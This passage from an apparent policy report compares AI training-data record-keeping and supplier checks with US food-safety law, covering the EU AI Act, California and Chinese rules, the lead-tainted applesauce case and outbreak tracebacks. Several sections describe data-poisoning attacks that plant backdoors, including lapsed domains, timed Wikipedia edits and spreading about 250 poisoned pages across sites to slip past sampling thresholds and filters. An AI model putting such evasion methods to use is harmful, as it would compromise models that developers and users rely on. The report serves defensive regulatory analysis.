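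Small suppliers remain a problem. The food rule exempts produce farms with sales of no more than $25,000 a year, on the assumption that a small farm can harm only a few people. Sales are a bad measure of risk for data, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor and a volunteer's free dataset can end up in dozens of models. But few volunteers would keep publishing if they had to produce records within 24 hours. The duty to keep records could instead fall on the first business that takes in the dataset, which would have to save a fixed copy, hash it and give it a code before using it.

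## What AI laws and standards already require to be recorded

Several laws and standards already call for records about training data, but mostly for purposes other than tracing contamination, such as protecting copyright or preventing discrimination. These records would help after a contamination if an investigator who found a harmful document in a released model's training data could use them to identify the party that introduced it.

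### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed data duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the business that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, usually the developer. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.

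*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider's data governance to cover how it collected the data, where they came from, and how it labelled, cleaned and combined them. Article 11 requires the provider to record this in technical documentation. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, that documentation must include, "where relevant", a general description of the datasets, information about their provenance, and an account of how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them.

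A provider that bought labelled X-rays from one vendor would probably name the vendor, and the investigator could start there. But a provider that trained on two billion web pages could write that they came from a public crawl. Neither provision mentions individual files, dataset versions or hashes. National authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems can read the documentation, but the public can't. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the Act has no general duty to keep the data themselves.

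None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Small and medium-sized firms, and those in the next size category, may fill in a simplified form instead of the full documentation.

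Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it to agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give. The amendment added AI models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines, but it didn't add datasets. A firm that labels data plainly supplies a service, but whether a finished dataset is a "component" of the system trained on it is open to argument. Adding "dataset" to the list could settle the point.

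Even on the generous reading, the agreement covers only the provider's immediate supplier, like the older food rules, and the supplier need not make a similar agreement with its own sources. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, so a volunteer who curates a free dataset has no obligation to the provider.

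The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act. With some exceptions, it now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to retain the data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting a dataset during an investigation, but it can't restore the link between a file and its source if nobody recorded it.

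### General-purpose models

Most web-scale training data go into general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other businesses build into their products. These models have their own rules, which already apply. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the provider to produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for businesses that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content.

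The technical documentation is the most promising of the three for a traceback. It must cover the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, filtered and cleaned them. The provider hands it over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. The recipients must protect trade secrets, which weakens the usual objection to detailed records. But the law doesn't require lot codes, and a provider could plausibly comply with a few pages about categories of data.

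Businesses that build on the model receive less information. They learn the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods, subject to protection of the provider's trade secrets. A company that makes a recruitment tool from someone else's model can document its own fine-tuning examples thoroughly, but it can repeat only what the provider has told it about the pretraining data.

Providers of open models are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption covers many of the models that other developers download and train further, leaving only the public summary for those models.

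### What a public summary can show

The AI Office published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights, above all copyright. A list of the largest sources may help a copyright owner find out whether a developer used a particular source, such as a newspaper's website, but it rarely helps an investigator who has a document and wants to know where it came from.

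The template requires providers to name large public datasets and summarise the web domains they crawled by listing the top 10% by volume of content, or a shorter list for smaller firms. An attacker who needs about 250 documents can spread them over many small sites that would not appear on the list. If the documents are on a very large site, the list names the site but not the page or user each document came from.

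OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release in September, gives even less detail. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, without saying which of the many crawls it used. In the field for domain names, it lists categories of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It names no private dataset, because the template asks for names only if they are publicly known. It says some training data came from users of its products, some from vendors, and some from its own models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and from unnamed specialised models, including third-party ones.

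An investigator with a harmful document could not rule out any of these routes. OpenAI also states that its crawled content was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Somebody else presumably collected the earliest material, and OpenAI doesn't name them in the summary.

To grade these summaries, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin broke the template into 242 checks and combined the results into one grade for transparency and one for usefulness, as described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they could find only five documents to assess, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The weakest was a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft had not labelled the file as a summary under the Act. Its answer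 to a question about the data used was that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Far more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80, of which the team has graded 64. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the team found none. The best grades went to small or public projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta earned more than a C+ for transparency, and GPT-6 Astra's received a D+ for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab complains that its researchers found some summaries almost by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation.

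The researchers score each summary against the template, so a good grade does not mean that a traceback would succeed. Bria, an image company, earned high marks partly because it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template demands little detail. Hugging Face scored well for SmolLM3, which it had modified from an earlier model, although its summary gave no details of that model and the researchers were unsure whether the law required any.

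The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can order corrections, but the Commission will not audit individual pieces of content (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*), so a false summary is harder to detect than a vague one.

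### California and China

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish on their websites a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The requirement covers systems released as far back as 2022. The law lists a dozen items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning or modification, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

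If developers named the owner of each dataset, an investigator would know whom to contact first. Developers have instead relied on the words "high-level" in the California statute. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and avoided details of particular datasets. Because everything a developer files becomes public, developers have a strong incentive to write as little as the statute allows. The summary required by the EU is also public and creates the same incentive.

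China's rules rely more on inspection by regulators than on public disclosure. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data from lawful sources and, when regulators inspect them, explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how they labelled it. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers should hold a licence for an open dataset, a contract for a purchased one, and collection records for data they gathered themselves. They should also test samples from each source.

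These documents should normally identify the immediate supplier. A contract identifies the vendor, but tracing the vendor's own sources depends on the vendor's records. Open datasets are harder to trace, because a licence covers what users may do with the data and contains little about who wrote any particular document. The Chinese system thus comes close to the one-step-back records kept for food.

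### Records meant for finding poisoned data

The UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is unusual in treating data poisoning as a reason to keep records. Its reasoning is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers who use public data should therefore document where they got it and how they used it. At a minimum, they should record the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. A developer who hears of an attack can then check whether the affected pages are in its datasets.

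With that record, an investigator who has a harmful document could find the page it came from. The collection time matters as much as the address because domains change hands. An address that belonged to a museum in March may belong by June to someone who bought the lapsed domain. On Wikipedia, the time would identify the version of the article and so the account that edited it, though perhaps not the person behind the account.

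The code also directs developers to publish hashes of the model components they share and to keep an audit trail of the system's design. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard remain voluntary. Within the code, the page-level minimum is only a recommendation, so a developer could claim to comply without it. The minimum also applies to public data, whereas vendors and annotation companies supply much of the material for later training.

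In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued similar guidance on data security for AI. It covers the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had described, buying lapsed domains and timing Wikipedia edits to come before a snapshot. The agencies recommend using hashes to check data on arrival, digitally signing approved changes, and keeping a signed log of the data's history in which people can add entries but not alter old ones.

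Such a log would help an investigator a great deal if it covered individual files and not just whole datasets, but it would not prevent contamination. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, compared the risks to AI data with established security practice and found that encryption and access controls do little against poisoning. A poisoned web page arrives through the proper channel, and a secure log would only record its arrival.

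### Bills of materials, provenance labels and signatures

Software companies increasingly supply a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can search their lists for that component. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. According to Sheh and Geappen, both now have fields for a model's training datasets, their provenance, their licences and ways to check their integrity. They compare a bill of materials to an ingredients list, and the better-known model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, to a nutrition label.

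A bill of materials could show an investigator that a model was trained on version 3 of a dataset, and perhaps who supplied it, but usually not where each of the dataset's million documents came from. A group convened by CISA has been working out which fields a bill of materials for AI systems needs, and a British project, TAIBOM, aims to describe the whole chain from training data to output. When Sheh and Geappen described TAIBOM in 2025, it covered only a single neural network, but commercial systems often combine several models.

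The Data Provenance Standards, written by a business group called the Data & Trust Alliance, are voluntary. Under them, the issuer of a dataset attaches a label that lists the issuer, the data's origin, the dates and method of collection, and the permitted uses. The label can also link to the labels of the datasets it was built from. If every curator filled in these links, an investigator could trace a dataset back through its sources, but the trace would stop at any curator who left them blank.

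Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, regard missing connections as the central weakness of all these tools. Model cards, dataset cards and AI bills of materials each describe one item, and no common system links the descriptions across organisations. The researchers who found abuse images in LAION-5B, for example, recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could generate a list of those models automatically, because no software linked the dataset to everything made from it.

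The publisher of a dataset or model can sign its hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. Developers can already sign models with free tools. Signatures make it much harder to pass off a tampered copy as the original and give investigators a party to question. But like a matching hash, a signature does not show that the content is harmless.

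Two systems from conventional software, SLSA and in-toto, go further and produce signed statements about how a file was built. For ordinary programs, other people can often check the statement by repeating the build and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check fails for training because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. An attacker who controls the training machines could therefore issue a valid-looking statement for a poisoned model, and nobody could refute it by training the model again.

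The proposed remedy is to separate the repeatable steps from the training run, which can't be repeated exactly. Many filters and deduplication programs give the same result every time, so an auditor who has the inputs and settings can rerun them and compare hashes. The auditor would then have to trust whoever kept the records only for the training run. This is promising for cases of contaminated data, because most of the steps an investigator must reconstruct come before training, but it works only if the developer has kept the inputs.

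### Missing and wrong records

Voluntary documentation has so far often been missing or incomplete. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a large analysis of Hugging Face, the main public host for models and datasets, which found that only 44.2% of models had model cards. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of the same host, which found that provenance information was often incomplete and rarely signed.

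The largest checks on datasets come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In 2023 it published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing and more than half of the entries contained errors. In a later audit, the group traced almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their original sources and found that many source restrictions were missing from the datasets' licences. More than 80% of the underlying content came with limits on commercial use, but fewer than a third of the datasets carried restrictive licences.

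These figures concern licences, so they don't measure how often a dataset's stated origin is false. They do show how unreliable information can become when people copy it by hand from one description to the next, which is another reason to let software attach the lot codes. A legal duty to fill in a provenance field might likewise lead many people to guess.

### How far each record would take an investigator

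The table assumes that everyone concerned follows the instrument in good faith.

| Instrument | Finest detail about the data | Who can see it | Applies | Route to the source of a harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | General description and provenance of datasets | Authorities and assessment bodies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Perhaps to a vendor or curator |
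| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Whatever the provider needs to comply | The two firms | From the same dates | At most one step back; unclear for datasets |
| AI Act, Article 53: technical documentation | Type and provenance; how obtained and selected | Authorities on request; a shorter version for businesses that build on the model | Since August 2025 | Perhaps to a vendor or curator |
| AI Act, Article 53: public summary | Large public datasets and largest web domains | Everyone | Since August 2025 | None, except by luck |
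| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners of datasets, at a high level | Everyone | Since January 2026 | Rarely beyond a broad category |
| China's measures and standard | Licences, contracts and collection records | Regulators on inspection | Since August 2023; standard since November 2025 | Usually to the immediate supplier |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Address and time of collection for scraped pages | The developer | Voluntary | To the web page, if the developer follows the recommendation |
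| Guidance from CISA, the NSA and partners | Signed log of origins and changes | Whoever keeps the log | Voluntary | To the source, if the log covers single files |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Datasets listed as components | Whoever receives the list | Voluntary | To a dataset's supplier |
| Data Provenance Standards | Issuer, origin and parent datasets | Whoever receives the label | Voluntary | Back through the datasets, until a label is missing |
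| Signed datasets and models | Identity of the signer | Anyone with the file | Voluntary | To the signer |

The binding rules require records only at the level of the dataset or its supplier, and the instruments that could identify a single page are voluntary. A legislator could narrow this gap by requiring the UK code's page-level record in the technical documentation that Article 53 already reserves for the authorities. The rule would also need to cover purchased data and require developers to link the inputs and outputs of each transformation.

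Cesarano and Monperrus note that a company that voluntarily discloses its data's lineage may increase its exposure to liability. Its records can give a claimant the evidence needed to win, while a careless competitor has no records to hand over. Requiring records from both would remove the competitor's advantage, provided that failing to keep them also had consequences.

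## Checking suppliers before their data are accepted

Records let an investigator find the source of contamination after it has done harm. American food law also requires many buyers to check their suppliers beforehand, and a data rule could give developers a similar duty. The food checks have failed badly several times, for reasons that would also apply to data.

### Five steps in US food law

Two sets of rules under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 require these checks. The Foreign Supplier Verification Program (FSVP) covers importers. The supply-chain part of the preventive controls rule covers factories that process ingredients bought from other firms. The FDA lists the steps for importers in *Final Rule on Foreign Supplier Verification Programs (FSVP) Key Requirements*, and the steps for factories are much the same.

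The firm starts with a hazard analysis for each food. The FDA told one importer in a warning letter, *WANABANA USA LLC* (2024), that the analysis must cover biological, chemical and physical hazards that are known or reasonably foreseeable, whether they occur naturally, get in by accident or are added for profit. The firm estimates how likely each hazard would be without controls and how serious the illness would be, considering who will eat the food. It must write the analysis down even if it finds no hazard.

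Next, the firm works out who controls each hazard. A factory can kill bacteria by cooking, but it can't cook lead out of cinnamon, so somebody further up the supply chain has to keep the lead out. According to Food Safety Magazine's *The Foreign Supplier Verification Program*, an importer should find out whether the foreign manufacturer or one of its suppliers controls the hazard.

The firm then approves suppliers, weighing the risk of the food against each supplier's safety record, and verifies that they control the hazard. It can use an onsite audit, testing, a review of the supplier's safety records or another suitable method. Under the federal rule on *Conducting supplier verification activities for raw materials and other ingredients*, the firm must verify the supplier before using the ingredient and periodically afterwards. For hazards that could cause serious illness or death, it must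 by default have an onsite audit done every year, unless it justifies another method in writing. A supplier's audit of itself doesn't count, but according to FindLaw's *Responsibilities of the receiving facility*, the firm may rely on an audit the supplier provides if a qualified third party carried it out.

As the last step, an importer that learns of a problem must promptly reconsider the supplier, take corrective action and find out whether its own programme was inadequate.

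The rule headed *Requirement to establish and implement a supply-chain program* requires a factory to have such a programme only for ingredients in which its own hazard analysis has identified a hazard that a supplier must control. A firm that wrongly dismisses a hazard breaks the law, but the mistake may go unnoticed until people fall ill.

### Why private audits pass dangerous plants

Food suppliers have passed audits shortly before their products were found to be contaminated. Peanut Corporation of America had just received a "Superior" rating from the most widely used auditor in the United States when investigators linked it to a salmonella outbreak in 2009. According to a column in the trade magazine Food in Canada, 691 people fell ill, nine died, and more than 3,900 products from 350 companies were recalled. The firm's chief executive later went to prison. In 2011 Jensen Farms, a Colorado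 cantaloupe grower, scored 96 out of 100, also a "superior" rating, shortly before its melons caused a listeria outbreak. The column reported 25 deaths, and the count later rose to 33. The company behind the contaminated spinach of 2006 had also just passed an audit, and its spokesperson said afterwards that nobody should rely on third-party audits to ensure food safety.

These cases show that a plant can score highly in an audit and still sell a lethal product. They don't show how often this happens, because a plant that passes and harms nobody attracts no attention. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, attribute part of the problem to a conflict of interest. Buyers typically require a supplier to obtain a certificate from a private auditor, and the supplier pays for it. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, and auditors want their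 business, so some auditors inspect less thoroughly and shade their risk ratings in the supplier's favour. They regard this conflict as built into any system in which the audited firm pays, and they give credit ratings and environmental audits as other examples.

One remedy is accreditation. The FDA can require certain imported foods to carry a certificate from an accredited body, and *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how these certifiers must prove their competence. But the firms that want the certificates still pay the certifiers, so accreditation improves certifiers' skills more than their incentives.

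Caroline Smith DeWaal, then a food safety campaigner at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, complained in Meat+Poultry's *Auditing implications* that auditors often work for the company they inspect, not the company that receives the food. Making the buyer hire the auditor would address her complaint, although a buyer that wants cheap ingredients may not want a strict auditor either. Lytton's 2019 *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* considers making careless auditors liable to the people they harm. Ronald Doering, a Canadian columnist on food law, concludes from another study of audits that buyers should also test for microbes and have staff who can judge what an audit report is worth.

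A data audit could be easier to check than a food audit. An inspector at a packing plant sees one day's work, and the food is gone by the time anyone doubts the report. A data auditor can examine the same files that the buyer will receive, and if someone keeps a copy of the lot, a second auditor can repeat the work. A regulator could re-audit a few random lots, which would give auditors a reason to be careful regardless of who pays them.

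### Lead in applesauce

In 2023 hundreds of American children ate applesauce flavoured with lead-tainted cinnamon. By March 2024 health officials had counted 519 confirmed, probable or suspected cases of lead poisoning, according to the FDA's *Investigation of Elevated Lead & Chromium Levels* (2023). The cinnamon contained lead chromate, which dishonest traders have used to make spices heavier and brighter. The FDA's leading hypothesis, according to *Post-Incident Response Activities*, is that someone adulterated the cinnamon for profit.

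The cinnamon left Sri Lanka as sticks, and Ecuadorian officials found no lead in samples of the unprocessed sticks. A mill in Ecuador ground them, and the powder changed hands before a distributor, Negasmart, sold it to Austrofood, the Ecuadorian company that made the applesauce. Three importers brought the applesauce into the United States. Ecuadorian officials named the miller as the likely source. The Examination's *Lead-tainted applesauce pouches sailed through gaps in US food safety system* reports that he denied adding lead chromate and that investigators found no contaminated cinnamon at his mill.

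No company in the chain had an express duty under US law to test for lead.

| Link | Duty under US law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter in Sri Lanka | None to test cinnamon sold to Ecuador | Says it ran its own lead tests |
| Mill in Ecuador | None; it did not ship to the US | Probably where the lead entered |
| Distributor in Ecuador | None; it did not ship to the US | Supplied a certificate of very low lead |
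| Manufacturer in Ecuador | Analyse hazards and verify its supplier; testing was one option | Tested neither the cinnamon nor the applesauce before shipping |
| Three US importers | Analyse hazards and verify the manufacturer; testing was one option | Relied on audits and certificates; one produced a single lot test |
| FDA at the border | Power to test, but no duty to test each shipment | Apparently ran no test |

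In its warning letter *AUSTROFOOD S.A.S* (2024), the FDA wrote that Austrofood had listed lead as a possible hazard in raw materials in its November 2022 hazard analysis but concluded that it needed no control. In its September 2023 analysis, the company considered lead in cinnamon specifically and dismissed it because the supplier had no history of problems. The FDA replied that lead is common in spices and that young children, the intended consumers, are especially sensitive to it. Austrofood's own programme called for yearly onsite audits of suppliers in Ecuador, but the company had given its supplier Negasmart only a "desk audit".

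The importers' checks failed in other ways. WanaBana USA, which had the same president as Austrofood, left heavy metals out of its hazard analysis. It held a certificate that listed the cinnamon's lead content as below 2 parts per million but gave no test date or method. FDA samples from the factory contained 5,110 and 2,270 parts per million, more than a thousand times as much. Another importer, Purcell International, had commissioned audits, but none addressed whether Austrofood controlled lead. The FDA says in *Purcell International* (2024) that a laboratory hired by the supplier tested one lot in June 2023 and found less than 0.08 parts per million. Pennsylvania officials later measured 1.44 parts per million in applesauce that Purcell had imported. The third importer had no written hazard analysis for the product when inspectors arrived, according to *Caribbean Produce Exchange LLC*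 (2024).

The Examination points out that auditors usually look only for the hazards that importers have named. Once the importers had overlooked lead, it could therefore pass through every later check. One auditor even gave Austrofood an A+. The contamination was discovered after routine screening found lead in the blood of two children in North Carolina. Their parents suspected the applesauce because only the children ate it, and state officials tested the pouches.

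Government inspections could not make up for these failures. The 2011 act called for about 19,000 foreign food inspections a year, but the FDA carried out about 1,200 in 2023. It had last visited Austrofood in 2019, and it has little authority over ingredient suppliers that don't ship to the United States. Ecuador's regulators had that authority, but they had never tested cinnamon for toxins, and nearly half of their laboratory equipment was out of service.

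A regulator in Washington or Brussels may have no power over an annotation subcontractor abroad, but it can require a developer that sells in its market to find out who that subcontractor is and to test what it delivers. This is a reason to place the duty to check data suppliers on the developer.

### Applying the steps to data

Published experiments have made poisoning foreseeable, so a developer could not reasonably leave it out of a hazard analysis. A vendor's clean history is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, since a backdoor can go unnoticed for years. The food rules mention deliberate adulteration for profit, but a data rule should cover sabotage for any motive. It should also account for how the model will be used, as the food rules account for who will eat the food. Data for an agent that can run commands on a company's computers need stricter checks than data for a program that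 sorts holiday photographs.

The developer must then ask where each hazard could enter and who could stop it there. Austrofood approved a distributor, but the lead probably entered at the mill. A developer could make the same mistake by approving a reputable data vendor that buys its conversations from an unknown subcontractor.

The steps for checking food suppliers need few changes to work for data vendors. China's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), forbids developers to use purchased data unless the seller can provide commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. The developer must review the commitments, the material and the data. These requirements are sensible, but paperwork alone doesn't show that data are safe, since Negasmart also supplied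 a certificate. A data rule should at least require any test report to identify the lot, date, method and sample size.

Paid annotators are easier to supervise because somebody knows who they are. The Chinese standard requires them to be trained and assessed before they start work, and it forbids the same person to label and review data within one task. A person must check a sample from every batch of ordinary annotated data. If the sample contains errors, annotators redo the batch, and if it contains illegal or harmful content, the developer discards the batch. For data meant to make a model safer, a reviewer must approve every item. Developers can review data this thoroughly because the datasets used in later training are small. The review might still miss a backdoor if the trigger is an innocent-looking phrase, or if the annotator and the reviewer work together.

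The Chinese standard applies the same content checks to open datasets as to other sources. A volunteer who gives away a dataset has no contract with the developer and is unlikely to pay for an audit, but the developer can still find out who can add material to it. Sherman gives the example of a dataset on a university's website. The university may have made the dataset or may only be hosting it for someone else. It may also let outsiders upload whatever they like, in which case its good name means little.

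Scraped pages often have no supplier to approve, and a developer can't check the owners of several million websites individually. The Chinese standard treats each domain as a source, which at least gives the developer something to assess. It also treats content fetched through a list of links as data that the developer collected itself, so a developer that downloads the images listed in an index can't leave the checks to the index's curator. This is a good rule, given the risk from lapsed domains.

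| Origin of the data | Whom the developer can approve | Useful checks before acceptance | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | The vendor and its subcontractors | Contract terms, audits, tests of each lot | Contamination from an undisclosed source |
| Paid annotators | The workers or their employer | Training, a separate reviewer, full review of small sets | Collusion; triggers that look harmless |
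| Volunteer-built dataset | Perhaps the maintainers | Who can add data; a fixed, hashed copy; content tests | Earlier contributions by unknown people |
| Scraped pages | Nobody, or at most a domain's owner | Hashes, recent changes of ownership, filters on every page | Poisoned pages on ordinary sites |

### "Know Your Supplier"

The most developed proposal for checking AI data suppliers comes from Sherman's report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He borrows the idea from banks and exporters, which must identify their customers. Under "Know Your Supplier", an organisation would first establish who owns its data suppliers, where they are incorporated, and whether they might be criminal fronts or under a foreign government's influence. These checks could reveal that a dataset comes from a university with military links, or that a freelance annotator has a history of hacking.

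The organisation would then examine the suppliers' security. Sherman recommends standard security terms in every contract, independent audits, a trial period for new suppliers and quarterly reviews of all suppliers. Staff would have to approve each exception individually. Suppliers could also have to provide a bill of materials and state what they do about poisoning, for instance how they filter their data.

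Two of these ideas would improve on what happened with the applesauce. Quarterly reviews take place even when no problem has been reported, whereas WanaBana took about three months after the recall to reassess Austrofood. A trial period lets a buyer examine a supplier's work before depending on it, although a patient attacker could deliver clean data until the trial ends. The supplier's statement about poisoning is weaker, because a buyer that can't verify it is relying on just another certificate. Ownership checks would probably have revealed little about the Ecuadorian mill.

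Sherman acknowledges that a lot of the data come from secretive companies or from free websites where nobody can tell who has handled them. Since good security at the supplier does little against poisoning, he also wants buyers to filter the data. The proposal is voluntary, and he offers no evidence of how many bad suppliers it would catch.

### Testing China's thresholds

China has gone further than other countries in setting numerical limits for acceptable data. Its standard requires developers to sample each source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must sample again after collection, with the same limit, and filter all the data before training. The standard lists 29 categories of such content, including subversion, pornography, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy.

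An appendix, included for reference, suggests how an assessor should test the filtered data. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 random items, and 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and 98% must pass. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt whether Chinese authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

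A sample of 4,000 items is plenty for detecting common faults. If 5% of a dataset is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 200 bad items on average. The limit is 160 bad items, so the dataset would pass by chance only about once in 500 tries. Even a fault that affects one document in a thousand has a 98% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

Poisoning can be far rarer. Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Let p be the poisoned share, here 0.00000025, and n the number of documents in a random sample. Each sampled document is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

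| Documents in the sample | Chance of including at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 50% |
| 12 million | 95% |
| 100 million (a tenth of the dataset) | Almost certain |

One person reading a document a minute would need about eight working years to read a million documents, and would still probably come across no poisoned ones. The software check covers a tenth of the dataset, which should include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But keyword lists and classifiers built to find pornography or subversion may not flag a page that teaches a model to respond to a trigger.

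The dataset would pass even if every poisoned document in the sample were recognised. The 98% pass mark allows two million bad documents in a sample of 100 million, so 25 would make no difference. The 5% limit on sources is also too loose to prevent poisoning. Applied to a billion documents, it would allow 50 million bad ones, which is 200,000 times as many as the attack needs.

Sampling each source separately helps if the attacker is careless. If all 250 poisoned documents are on one small site that contains little else, almost any sample from that site will include some. An attacker can avoid detection by placing one document on each of 250 sites that have a thousand pages each. A sample of 100 pages from one of these sites has only a one in ten chance of including the poisoned page, and even if it does, the site would pass the 5% test.

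The Chinese thresholds are still useful for the problem the standard mainly addresses, which is what a chatbot might say to the public. A model is more likely to repeat content that is common in its training data, so sampling suits that problem. It also suits poor labelling, spam, and the wrong or out-of-date material that a careless vendor might deliver. The standard deals with backdoors separately, by requiring regular inspection of the model. For illegal material such as images of child abuse, no percentage is acceptable, so a developer has to check every file.

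### What filters and source controls add

A filter examines every document rather than a sample, so its success depends on the share of poisoned documents it recognises. One that catches 90% would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 25, well below the 100 that failed in the same experiments. The attacker could respond by planting 2,500, which would leave 250. Against a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need 25,000. Cutting the share that a filter misses to a tenth forces the attacker to plant ten times as many documents, unless the attacker can discover how the filter works and write documents that pass.

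Filters also discard good data. If a filter wrongly rejects one clean document in a thousand, a developer with a billion documents loses a million to remove at most 250 contaminated ones. Such losses matter more in food. Scott Faber, a former food industry lobbyist, told The Examination that his side had opposed more testing under the 2011 act because it would destroy too much product. For a web crawl, losing 0.1% of the documents hardly matters, as long as the filter doesn't remove most of the material in a small language or on a specialised subject. Data rules can therefore require much stricter screening than food producers would accept.

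Source controls limit how many documents an attacker can plant. Besides checking hashes, a developer can hold back pages from domains that recently changed hands and cap the number of documents it takes from any one site or contributor. An attacker who needs 25,000 documents to get past a filter would have to spread them over many sites, which costs money and leaves more traces. But these controls can't stop someone from posting a few pages on a large, respectable forum, and a low cap would exclude much of the useful material on big sites.

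A rule could keep percentage limits for common faults but suspend any lot with even one confirmed poisoned document until the developer has searched for others from the same source. China similarly invalidates a batch of annotations if it contains one piece of illegal content. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the first one found may be the developer's only warning before training begins.

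## Tracing a harmful behaviour back to its source

Some contamination will get past suppliers' checks and developers' filters, and an investigator will have to work backwards from the harm to its source. Food regulators call this a traceback. They interview people who fell ill about what they ate, compare germs from patients and from food, and follow shipping records from restaurants and shops towards a common supplier. Any one of these methods can mislead, because people forget ingredients, a sample can contain the wrong germ, and records can lead to dozens of farms. In two well-known outbreaks, officials blamed the wrong food before they had put all the evidence together.

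### Tomatoes before peppers, 2008

On 22 May 2008, New Mexico's health department told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about four people infected with the same strain of salmonella. Investigators began by interviewing 19 patients at length to decide which foods to study. According to CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008), only five of the 19 mentioned eating peppers other than bell peppers, so the first large study did not ask about jalapeños.

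That study compared 51 patients with 106 healthy people of similar age from the same areas. Of those who answered, 88% of the patients and 64% of the healthy people had eaten raw tomatoes. The odds of having eaten them were nearly seven times as high for a patient as for a comparable healthy person (odds ratio 6.7). The FDA warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas about certain tomatoes on 3 June and extended the warning nationwide on 7 June.

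FDA staff traced the tomatoes that several patients had eaten, but the shipping records didn't lead back to a common packer, distributor or growing area. Laboratories found no salmonella on any tomato, and people kept falling ill.

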